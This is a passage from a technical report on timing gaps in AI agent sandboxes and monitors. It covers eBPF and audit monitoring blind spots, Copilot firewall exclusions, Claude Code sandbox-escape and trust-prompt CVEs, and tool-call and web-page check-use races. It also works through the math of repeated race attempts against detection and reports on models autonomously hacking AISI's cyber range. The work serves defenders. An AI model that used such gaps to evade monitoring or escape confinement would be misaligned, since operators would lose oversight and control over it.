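A lost event can also corrupt the monitor's later records. If the monitor misses an exec, it may attribute the new program's actions to the program that previously ran in the same process. Datadog checks for this by comparing the program file on record with the real one and rereads the process's details from procfs if they differ.

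In 2022 Datadog's tool and Cilium interfered with each other because of the order in which they started. Both attach eBPF programs to the same point in a pod's network interface. Datadog's program sometimes loaded first and took the identifier that Cilium always used, and Cilium then replaced it with its own program. Datadog's cleanup code misread the change, deleted Cilium's program and cut the pod off from the network. The failure took down working services but did not give the pods too much access. Outages like this make operators wary of strict settings.

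### The audit system and its boot setting

Many security tools still use the Linux audit system, an older recorder. Its daemon, auditd, starts during boot, after some other processes. When the kernel creates a process, it sets up the data needed to audit that process's system calls only if auditing is already on. A process created before auditing is turned on never gets that data, so rules about system calls never match it.

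The kernel boot setting audit=1 fixes this by turning on auditing before the first ordinary process starts. Without it, an agent harness that started before auditing stays invisible to these rules, but the commands it launches later are new processes and do appear in the log. An operator who sees those commands might reasonably assume that the log covers the harness too.

Audit records events without blocking them. If the kernel can't deliver audit records, it only prints a warning by default. An administrator can configure it to halt the whole machine instead, which makes audit fail closed, but few operators would accept that for a coding agent.

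### Monitoring that follows an agent's processes

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built an eBPF monitor specifically for AI agents. They were concerned that a monitor that checks at intervals could miss an agent's temporary script that finishes within milliseconds, so Agent-Warden records each event as it happens. The operator specifies the agent's main process, and the monitor marks everything that the process influences.

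Let m(x) be 1 if a process or file x is marked and 0 if not. When a process creates a child, writes a file or reads one, influence passes from some u to some v, and the monitor updates

m(v) ← m(v) ∨ m(u),

where ∨ means "or". A child of a marked process is thus marked from birth, and so is any file the child writes. An unrelated program that later reads the file becomes marked too. In a test of such a chain, the monitor reconstructed every expected step in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on each of two machines. It slowed a burst of process and file activity by between 0.2% and 3.5%.

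Under the same rule, marking the agent late can leave its existing child processes unmarked. Suppose the agent creates a helper process at second 3 and the operator marks the agent at second 5. The helper was created when m(agent) was 0, so it and the files it writes stay unmarked unless the helper reads a marked file. To cover the helper, the operator has to mark the agent before it creates any children, or find and mark the existing ones separately.

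Agent-Warden can also lose its marks on files, because it keeps them in memory and the kernel may discard them when memory runs short or the machine reboots. The monitor doesn't follow operations through io_uring or memory-mapped files, which leaves standing gaps in its record. It can help explain what an agent did but can't yet block the agent's actions, which Cui and colleagues leave to future work.

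## What agent products leave uncovered at the start

A cluster operator chooses a network plugin and decides when its rules apply, but the vendor of a finished agent product makes most of these choices. According to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), the coding agents Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. But besides running the model's commands, these products install dependencies, read a project's settings and start helper programs, and some of this happens outside the sandbox or before the agent begins work.

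### Which processes Copilot's firewall covers

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a programming task in a temporary environment, normally on GitHub's own machines. By default, a firewall limits its internet access. GitHub cites the risk of leaks from unexpected behavior or malicious instructions. The firewall lets Copilot reach the hosts it needs to work with GitHub, plus a recommended list of package repositories, container registries and similar services. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its pull request (its proposed change to the code), listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

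The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't cover the project's setup steps or any MCP servers, which are programs that provide outside tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may also get past the firewall, and that users should not consider it a comprehensive security solution. GitHub listed the same limits when the product was still called Copilot coding agent.

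Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through Bash. It misses setup steps, which run before the agent can start anything through Bash, and MCP servers, which the product starts separately. A Kubernetes pod waiting for its network policy is normally covered within seconds, but an MCP server in Copilot stays outside the firewall for as long as it runs, so an operator has to review each server's network access separately.

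Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have a similar division. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands under file and network limits that the user controls. It presents sandboxing an MCP server as a separate example, which suggests that the user has to arrange it.

Nono is an open-source sandbox that uses Landlock. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), a newer feature gives each tool call its own narrow authority instead of broad permissions for the whole session. A container or small virtual machine limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent inside still holds every key its user gave it. Per-call limits reduce that problem, but they require the sandbox to have the right limits ready many times in a session instead of once.

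### Why setup runs under looser rules

An agent usually needs a project's libraries and tools before it can build or test the code. Copilot can find and install them by trial and error, but GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* calls this slow and unreliable. Copilot may also be unable to download private packages. A project can therefore provide a file of setup steps that install everything the same way each time, before the agent starts.

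Setup steps may need to contact servers that the agent should not reach. Suppose a company keeps private packages on an internal server. It could let the agent reach that server for the whole session, or fetch the packages during setup and leave the server off the agent's allowlist. The second option gives the agent less access, so looser rules during setup can make the rest of the session safer, but only if the code that runs during setup is trustworthy.

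That is hard to establish. The setup file takes effect only when it is on the repository's default branch, so somebody with permission to merge changes has normally accepted it. But even a short, reviewed file can install hundreds of packages that nobody in the company has read, and package installers often run code that comes with the packages. By Anderson's reasoning, all of that code becomes part of the security apparatus. GitHub advises projects to give the setup job the lowest permissions it needs, and Copilot receives a separate token for its own work. Both measures limit what a bad package could do, but neither filters the package's network traffic.

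The setup phase can also be long. GitHub lets a project set a time limit of up to 59 minutes on the setup job, whereas the open period in Amazon's network plugin usually lasts one to three seconds. But the model has not started work yet, so the main danger then is planted code rather than the model's own choices.

If a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work with the environment as it is. This makes sense for a missing library, because the agent can try to install it through Bash. The firewall covers that installation, though it doesn't cover the setup steps.

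The same behavior is worse if a later step was meant to restrict something. Suppose a project has four steps:

1. Install the compiler.
2. Download private packages, using a stored credential.
3. Delete the credential.
4. Add a stricter network rule.

If step 2 fails because the package server is down, the agent starts with the credential still in place and without the stricter rule. Any restriction that depends on the setup phase fails open in this way. Moving the restricting steps to the top of the list would not fully solve the problem, because the agent starts even if one of them fails. It is safer to build such restrictions into the machine or the network around it, where a failed installation can't remove them.

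### When a product cannot apply its own limits

Copilot treats an unusable firewall more strictly than a failed setup step. The firewall doesn't work on self-hosted runners, which are machines the customer provides. GitHub blocks the agent there until the customer turns the firewall off in the repository's settings, and it tells the customer to configure other network controls. Once the firewall is off, the agent's network access depends entirely on those controls.

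The firewall doesn't work on Windows either. GitHub recommends running the agent on Windows only where customers can add network controls of their own.

Teams can also put a separate sandbox around an agent. Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, a comparison from the security company Kudelski, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell. These tools also differ in what they need before they can start:

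- Nono has no native Windows version yet. Windows users run it in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which has a real Linux kernel, so Landlock works there as usual.
- Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and a network that denies connections by default, according to Docker. The network therefore fails closed if a rule is missing.
- OpenShell's gateway has refused to start without authentication since version 0.1.6, which NVIDIA released on 27 October 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*. That fails closed, but authentication controls who may use the gateway. It doesn't show that the limits around an agent are in force.

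### A settings file that did not exist yet

An agent product can have its sandbox in place before the first command runs and still leave something uncovered. Claude Code had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-25725. Its sandbox uses bubblewrap, a Linux program that restricts a process's view of the file system. Commands inside the sandbox could write to the directory that held the project's settings, so Claude Code had to protect the settings files individually.

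According to MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), settings.json had no protection if it didn't exist when Claude Code started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. After a restart, these hooks would run with the host's privileges.

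A sandbox that protects only the files it finds at startup leaves any file that needs protection but is created later open for the rest of the session. The startup window here was zero, because the sandbox was in force before the untrusted code ran. The mistake was to fix the list of protected files at startup when new files could still be created. The damage would come in a later session that trusted such a file.

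As in runc's masking flaw with the missing null device, a protection depended on an object that might not exist, and the program continued without it. A read-only mount needs something to cover, so any sandbox that relies on such mounts has trouble protecting a missing file. Such a sandbox can create an empty placeholder and protect that, or make the whole directory read-only.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), users with automatic updates received the fix without doing anything. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 8.8, while MITRE rates it at 7.7 on a newer version of the scale. When MITRE published its record on 6 February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported no known exploitation of the flaw.

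### Code that runs before the trust prompt

A project from a stranger may contain settings and code as well as text, so Claude Code asks at startup whether the user trusts the project. Rashidi describes two flaws that let a project act before the user had confirmed trust. In versions before 1.0.111, Claude Code could run the project's code (CVE-2025-59536). In versions before 2.0.65, a malicious project could send out data while it loaded, including the user's Anthropic API keys (CVE-2026-21852).

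Rashidi likens CVE-2025-59536 to a check-use race, but it fits the definition of a startup window better, because the use came before the check and nothing needed to change in between. Here t0 is when the project's code first runs, and t1 is when the user answers the prompt. If the user takes 20 seconds to read the prompt and look at the project, W is 20 seconds. A user who checks more carefully is therefore exposed for longer, and answering "no" doesn't undo what the code has already done.

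To fix this, the product has to treat the project as plain data until the user answers the prompt, not just show the prompt faster. Until then, it must not run any of the project's code or apply any project settings that could start a program or send data.

Even with the right order, a user's single answer may have to cover a project that keeps changing. Rashidi identifies a wider pattern in research on coding agents: a system checks an authorization once and then trusts it indefinitely. If a product remembers answers by directory, a user who trusts a project on Monday has also accepted whatever a colleague adds to it on Tuesday. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies here. The product could record which settings the user approved and ask again when they change, though people who see the same question every day may stop reading it.

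Trust prompts also don't help if a trusted project's commands bypass the sandbox. Cursor's handling of workspace hooks had this flaw until version 3.0.0 fixed it, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

These flaws affect ordinary use. Rashidi points to the rules of the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, which had a category for coding agents. Entrants had to exploit a flaw through a common task, for example with a repository they controlled, and could not rely on the agent's permissionless modes.

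### Commands whose surroundings change after a check

Many products also check individual commands, running those they classify as harmless and asking the user about others. Such a check may parse the command correctly but miss surrounding context that affects what the command does. Docker describes a Cursor flaw of this type that the security firm Pillar reported in August 2025 and Cursor fixed the following January. Cursor now fails closed, asking for approval whenever its parser cannot classify a command.

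Docker argues that the underlying problem remains, because checking a command's text can't control the environment in which the command later runs. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in saying this, but there is independent evidence that text checks are weak. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, an automated tool that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Most of those weaknesses are probably gaps in the lists that don't depend on timing. Whether or not timing is involved, limiting the operation itself, such as opening a file or making a connection, is more reliable than checking the text of the command.

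### Races between tool calls

Agents also make their own checks. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar with one tool call and book it with the next. The model often takes a second or more between the calls to process the result and choose the next step. If a colleague books the same hour in the meantime, the agent acts on outdated information.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test set for this problem from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They started with 97 tasks and removed those about prompt injection and those with only one tool call. They checked the remaining 66 by hand for possible check-use races, in which a later call relies on something that an earlier call read and that could have changed since, and found them in 56 tasks. This shows how common the pattern is, but not how often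 it would cause harm, since many of the changes may be unlikely or harmless.

They tried three defenses, mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable.
- Monitoring the sequence of tool calls for risky pairs, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% of those that the agent actually planned.
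- Fusing two tools into one, so that the second call follows the first without waiting for the model. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three together, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of actions the agent carried out) with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. If each of the 66 tasks produced one trajectory, the number of tasks with a vulnerability fell from about eight to about five.

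The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the 66. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the combined test counted only what the automatic monitor found. The monitor caught 14% of vulnerable plans, and

0.14 × 55 ≈ 8, or about 12% of 66.

This match could be a coincidence. But if it is the explanation, most of the vulnerable trajectories remained after the defenses, and the monitor didn't detect them.

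The shorter gap is the stronger result. An outside service could still change during the remaining 0.08 seconds, although Lilienthal and Hong describe a fused tool as atomic, meaning that nothing can come between the check and the use. Fusing also works best when the second action follows mechanically from the first result. If the agent has to read an email before deciding how to reply, fusing can't simply remove the model's thinking time.

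### When a web page changes before the click

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a race condition within a single step. A browser agent looks at a page, decides what to click and then clicks, but the page can change before the click. On the Forbes homepage, for example, a late advertisement can cover part of the area the agent was about to click. This can happen without an attacker, but someone who controls a page could also cause it deliberately.

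Let B(a, s) be the thing that an action a refers to when the page is in state s, such as a particular button or price. The race causes an error when

B(a, s_check) ≠ B(a, s_use).

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that they built and five real websites. The cases covered three sorts of change. Some moved or covered parts of the page, and others altered information that the agent had relied on, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 when the user's limit was $600. In the rest, something expired, such as a one-time password. (The formula fits expired passwords less well, because the agent still fills in the right box. It has missed a deadline.)

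Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. They click at screen coordinates, where a different button may have appeared. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, identify a button by its place in the page's underlying structure, so they can still find it if it moves on the screen. They failed only when information changed or something expired. Identifying the right button doesn't help if the price beside it has changed, and none of the ten designs prevented that kind of error.

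The proposed defense records changes to the page while the model generates its next action, then checks the record just before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, the agent stops and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added the defense to one of the agents, OpenAI's sample application, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent, which had failed every case without the defense, didn't fail in any of these 140 runs. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as about 2% (at 95% confidence). Instructing the agent to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference.

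The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left about 0.13 seconds before the action. If the model takes ten seconds to plan, the check shortens the interval by a factor of about 77. Jiang and colleagues argue that the remaining interval would be very hard for an attacker to hit, because planning time varies and the page can't observe it. An attack is still possible, though, because the check and the action are not a single atomic operation.

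An agent that stopped before every action would also have a failure rate of zero on this measure, so a fair assessment must include how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as refreshed advertisements, can cause unnecessary interruptions. Stopping when a password has expired avoids a pointless submission, but the user still isn't logged in.

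### How these races differ from kernel races

The runc and seccomp races let hostile code get past a policy. In the two agent studies, the agent itself is misled, and every action it takes is within its permissions. Landlock or a network filter would not stop an agent from buying a ticket for $700, because the agent is allowed to use the ticket site. Earlier or stricter confinement therefore does little to prevent these errors.

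The timing is also much easier for an attacker, because the model's processing time leaves a window of seconds. The change can come from another person, a web server or an ordinary page update, with no access to the agent's machine.

A web page or a shared calendar usually offers no equivalent of the file descriptors that fixed runc, because the agent doesn't control the system that hosts it. That system has to accept an action together with a condition. For example, a ticket site could accept an order to buy only if the price is still at most $600. Jiang and colleagues suggest something similar for browsers. An agent would submit a click along with a description of the expected target, and the browser would carry out the click only if the target still matched. They also suggest letting an agent briefly freeze a small part of a page while it acts.

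MCP tools can raise the same problem. An agent may check a tool's description when it first finds the tool, then rely on that check for every later call, even though the tool's behavior can change. Rashidi notes that researchers have mostly studied this separately from check-use races, and suggests checking again immediately before use as a possible defense against both. For a remote tool, a fresh check shortens the interval between check and call from days to perhaps a fraction of a second, but the owner can still change the tool in that time.

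## When a short window can be used

A window of a fraction of a second can be serious, while one of several minutes can be harmless. Code can gain something from a window only under three conditions:

- The code runs while the window is open, and an attacker or the agent itself has influenced what it does.
- Something valuable is within its reach at that time, such as a credential or a private file.
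- The effect remains after the restrictions arrive.

In Amazon's standard mode, a pod can start with two seconds of unfiltered network access. If the pod holds a cloud credential and immediately runs a planted package, the package can send the credential to an attacker, who still has it after the network policy takes effect. All three conditions then hold. If the pod has no secrets and can reach only public websites, the second condition probably fails. If the package instead uses extra processor time before a cgroup limit takes effect, the third condition fails, because the limit ends the extra use.

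If an agent receives control only after its sandbox is complete, it can't meet the first condition for that sandbox's startup window, because the window closed before the model issued its first command. The agent can use a startup window only by influencing a later start.

### Influencing a later start

Agents often influence later starts in ordinary work. For example, one command writes a build script and the next runs it, so the agent's code is present from the second command's first instruction. Any seccomp filter or Landlock ruleset that the new process inherits already applies at that point, so there is no new window for those controls. But if the harness runs the second command in a new pod, the network plugin has to enroll that pod, and the agent's code may be running before the pod is enrolled.

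An agent has more influence when it builds an image, because the Dockerfile it edits affects both what a later container runs and how the runtime sets it up. A Dockerfile was enough to trigger one of runc's November 2025 flaws. An operator who runs only images from the company's own build server may still be running one that an agent built from a stranger's repository.

A restart can also bring saved changes into effect, as in Claude Code's settings-file flaw (CVE-2026-25725). The code doesn't have to act quickly, because it can prepare the file at any point in a long session and then wait for an update, a crash or the end of the working day to cause the restart.

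Some products require a person to accept a change before it can affect a later start. Copilot takes its setup steps only from the repository's default branch, so an agent's edit to the setup file has no effect on later sessions until someone merges it. This works as long as the reviewer notices and understands the edit. For any agent, it is worth listing the files that it can write and that a later start will read or run.

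### Windows that open every time

Some windows open at every start and last about as long each time. Code that runs from the first instruction doesn't need luck to use one, but it has to finish in time. If the window lasts W and the code needs a time ℓ, the chance of finishing is

P(W ≥ ℓ).

Suppose W is equally likely to be anything from one to three seconds. An action that takes half a second always finishes, one that takes two seconds finishes half the time, and one that takes four seconds never does. If the operator makes the window ten times shorter, an action that takes 0.1 seconds still always finishes. Shortening the window may therefore do nothing against prepared code, even if it works well against accidental faults.

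Some published container flaws that look like races can also be exploited without lucky timing. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) measured how often known attacks succeeded against software that still had the flaws. For runc's console flaw, CVE-2025-52565, they assumed a malicious configuration that shared the container's device directory. A link planted there in advance was then enough for the attack to succeed in all 200 runs.

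### Races won only some of the time

In most check-use races, a change must happen between the check and the use, so many tries fail. The attack on runc's 2021 mount race succeeded in 603 of 2,000 tries, or 30%, although that interval typically lasted no more than 28 microseconds. If container setup takes one second (an invented figure), a single accidental change at a random moment would fall in the interval about once in 36,000 starts, so deliberate timing would have made success roughly 11,000 times as likely.

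An attacker may also be able to try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.001, for example, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 tries and 99% after about 4,600. One person attacking one server might find that many tries impractical, but on a platform that starts 5,000 containers a day, with one try in each, the chance would reach 99% within a day.

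For the measured container races, the formula gives much smaller numbers:

| Flaw | Successes in Naeem and Henry's tests | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| runc mount race (CVE-2021-30465) | 603 of 2,000 | 13 |
| NVIDIA toolkit race (CVE-2025-23359) | 31 of 200 | 28 |
| runc label race (CVE-2019-19921) | 15 of 200 | 60 |
| runc masking flaw (CVE-2025-31133) | 8 of 200 | 113 |

The last column is a rough guide, because it assumes that the measured rate holds on other machines and that tries are independent. Suppose an attack never works on half of a provider's machines and works once in 500 tries on the rest. The average p is still 0.001, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries on one randomly chosen machine has only about a 43% chance of succeeding, and more tries on that machine can't raise the chance above 50%. Dependence between tries can also help the attacker, who may learn from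 each failure and time the next try better.

### When someone notices the failures

Repeated tries are less useful if failures attract attention. Suppose each failed try has a probability d of being caught, and the operator then ends the series. The series ends either in a success, which has probability p on each try, or in a caught failure, which has probability (1 − p)d. With no limit on the number of tries, the attacker's overall chance of success is

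p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The detection rates below are illustrative. The first success rate is also illustrative, while the other two match runc's masking flaw and mount race.

| Success per try | 1% of failures caught | 10% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 81% | 29% | 8% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% |

Even weak detection is very effective against a race that an attacker wins once in 1,000 tries. An attacker who wins 30% of the time will probably succeed before anyone notices, unless the operator catches a large share of the failures.

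Some failures leave traces. In Naeem and Henry's tests of the mount race, runc refused the altered mount in 685 of the 1,397 failed tries, and the attacker lost the race in the other 712. If an operator had stopped the attacker at the first refusal, the chance of an earlier success would have been 603 / (603 + 685), or about 47%.

Someone also has to act on a refusal. The "possible attack detected" error that Sarai described appeared on busy systems with no attacker. If one ordinary start in 1,000 produced such an error, a platform with 5,000 starts a day would get five false alarms a day, and its staff might soon stop investigating them. Software that automatically replaces failed containers could even give an attacker another try. An operator who relies on detection therefore needs a rule that stops the workload after a suspicious failure.

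### A defense that relied on losing races

Two papers, from 2004 and 2005, show how badly the independence assumption can fail against an adversary. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) studied an old race in Unix programs that run with root's privileges on behalf of ordinary users. Such a program checks whether the user is allowed to open a file and then opens it, but the user can switch the file in between. Dean and Hu proved that, under the existing system calls and some stated restrictions, no program could prevent this if the attacker could win every race.

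They therefore tried to make winning every race very unlikely. Their program repeats the check and the opening k more times, and stops unless it gets the same file each time. An attacker has to win at least 2k + 1 races. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability p, the attack succeeds with a probability of about

p²ᵏ⁺¹.

To estimate p, they ran an attack on the unprotected program. It succeeded once in 1.5 million tries on a single-processor Linux machine, and in about 12% of tries on a machine with two processors. They suggested k = 7, which requires 15 wins, and estimated the attacker's chance at below 10⁻¹⁵. (With the two-processor rate, the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁴, which would still have been ample.)

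Dean and Hu called the assumption of independent, identical races "obviously not realistic". They thought moderate variation would do little harm, because the attacker's overall chance would still be a product of 15 probabilities. Their main concern was an attacker who could stay synchronized with the program and win almost every race, and they proposed random delays to prevent this. When they tested the idea with races deliberately made easy to win, the attack succeeded almost every time with no extra rounds, but in only 0.55% of tries with five.

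A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated the defense at its suggested setting in a paper with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. If the 15 races had been independent, a 92% success rate would mean winning each one about 99.4% of the time.

Adding more races didn't stop the attack. With k = 1,000, the attacker had to win 2,001 races in a row, and still succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux. Dean and Hu's formula, with the highest p they measured, gives a chance of success below 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰.

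*Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, explains that an attacker could often lengthen the interval and tell when it had opened. It quotes Alan Hu's admission that the 2005 paper had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. Hu added that the theory remained valid but depended on the attacker having a real chance of losing races. Tsafrir and colleagues proposed a stronger version of the defense, which other researchers later broke too.

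Dean and Hu multiplied correctly, but they were wrong to treat a success rate measured with one attack as if no attacker could do much better. Naeem and Henry conclude from their own tests that the rate depends on the attack's engineering and the host, not on the race. For runc's mount race, the rate ranged from 8% to 94% across setups. For the same type of race in crun, a simple attack succeeded between 0.10% and 1.6% of the time on identical virtual machines, and a more elaborate one reached 29%. An attacker needs about 4,600 tries for a 99% chance of success at a rate of 0.10%, but only 14 at 29%.

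The same thing happened with races inside operating system kernels. *ExpRace* tested ten real flaws that it classed as hard to exploit. Ordinary attempts failed for 24 hours, but a new method succeeded on all ten in 10 to 118 seconds.

### What "hard to exploit" measures

Tight timing has often counted as a reason for less concern in security ratings. The severity scores for the runc flaws come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines ratings for how an attack works and what damage it can do. *Attack Complexity*, a page from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, collects the definitions of complexity from successive versions of CVSS. Version 1 gave a race condition as an example of high complexity. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, still rates a race that needs multiple attempts as high complexity under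 version 3.1.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) changed this. Attack complexity now covers only the security measures an attacker must get around, regardless of the time or number of attempts the attack takes. A race counts under a separate metric, attack requirements, which covers conditions that arise from how the system runs. Sarai accordingly rated all three runc flaws of November 2025 as low in attack complexity, with attack requirements present.

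The security company Checkmarx gives the example of CVE-2024-6387, a race in the OpenSSH remote-login server, which scores 8.1 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.2 under version 4.0. The versions also differ in other ways, so the new treatment of races may not explain the whole increase.

Version 4.0 is an improvement, because a race that takes 200 tries to win is not complex if a program can make the tries unattended. The skill to build such an attack is also less scarce than it was. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model autonomously exploited subtle race conditions on Linux.

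A failed demonstration is weak evidence that a race is hard to win. Naeem and Henry ran an attack on a flaw in the Cyrus mail server 200 times without success. When they used a test tool to force the change to happen between the check and the use, all ten runs succeeded. Even if the ordinary tries were independent, 200 failures would rule out only success rates above about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At a rate of 1.5%, an attacker would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

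Tight timing is a good reason to call a flaw hard to exploit only if something limits the number of tries or stops the attacker after a failure. A server that locks an account after three failures has such a limit, but an agent platform that starts a fresh container for every task may not. Without a limit, a low success rate mostly determines how long the attacker has to wait. Even with one, the success rate should be based on the best attack anyone can build, which is hard to know in advance.

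### Windows that expose nothing useful

Many windows expose nothing of value. If an attempt to exploit a window succeeds with probability P and causes the operator a loss of V, the expected loss is P × V, so the timing doesn't matter when V is zero. A startup window may not be worth closing if the agent works on public code in a disposable machine, with no credentials and no route to internal services.

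Other protections can also stop an attacker who wins the race. An attacker in a container with a suitable user namespace can win the race in runc's masking flaw and still lack permission to write to the exposed file. Naeem and Henry's test of a 2021 flaw in sudo, a program that runs commands as another user, worked only after they had stopped SELinux from blocking operations and switched off a kernel protection for links. The flaw's advisory lists both conditions as necessary, so either protection alone blocks the attack.

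An operator can accept that a flaw with a high CVSS score is severe in general and still give it low priority on a machine where exploiting it would gain the attacker nothing. The vendor's published score normally assumes a reasonable worst case and a vulnerable configuration. FIRST expects the people who run the software to adjust that score for known attacks and for their own protections.

That judgment holds only while the machine is unchanged. If a colleague adds an access token to the image to save time, the same window exposes the token at the next start. Write access can also matter. A container with no secrets may share a package cache with containers that have them, and a file it plants there during the window can remain for weeks after the window closes.

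An operator can check for such changes by listing the credentials, files and network services that a program can reach as it starts. No similar check can rule out that someone will find a faster attack, so having nothing valuable within the program's reach is a better reason to leave a window open than the window being short.

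## What tests and incidents show about agents and gaps

To deliberately use one of these windows, an agent would need the skill to find it and a reason to try. Evidence about skill comes mostly from security tests in which researchers tell a model to attack something. Evidence about willingness comes from tests and accidents in which nobody told the model to exceed its limits. A model's skill and willingness can differ, since a very skilled model may stay within its limits while a weaker one carelessly uses a gap that somebody left open.

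### Whether agents can find the flaws

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional research company. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for three OpenAI models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds the median time and cost of a successful run.

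| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions (at 95% confidence). GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so OpenAI's models went from failing every run to succeeding in every run within about four months. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

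The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI compared this to starting with an attacker already inside. Zorz adds that one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

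AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve it. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion.

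In Zero Energy, AISI scored whether a model took control of part of the network. It didn't score races or startup windows separately, so a model could solve the range every time and still be poor at winning a race inside a container runtime.

AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The careful engineering that made a large difference in Naeem and Henry's tests requires the same kind of patient experiment. The models can also keep working for a long time. At one try per second, a 15.4-hour run allows about 55,000 tries, roughly 12 times as many as an attacker needs for a 99% chance of winning a one-in-a-thousand race. Nobody was watching in AISI's test, but a real operator might notice long before the run ended.

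Carlini and colleagues' report of an Anthropic model exploiting subtle race conditions on Linux is more direct evidence about timing, but it doesn't show how often a model would succeed against an up-to-date agent sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for container breakouts that AISI introduced in March 2026, is more relevant here than a test on a corporate network, though its first results predate both Astra models.

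Results on real software are less uniform. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class, Elite. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels don't reliably predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

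Models can also find mistakes in how people have set up a system. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several problems. These were standing gaps, which a model can look for at any time, so defenders can also use models to find them first.

This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that an agent can't find an obscure timing flaw. The evidence that agents can find gaps is much stronger for gaps that stay open, and public tests don't yet give a success rate for startup or enrollment windows.

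### Whether agents use gaps unasked

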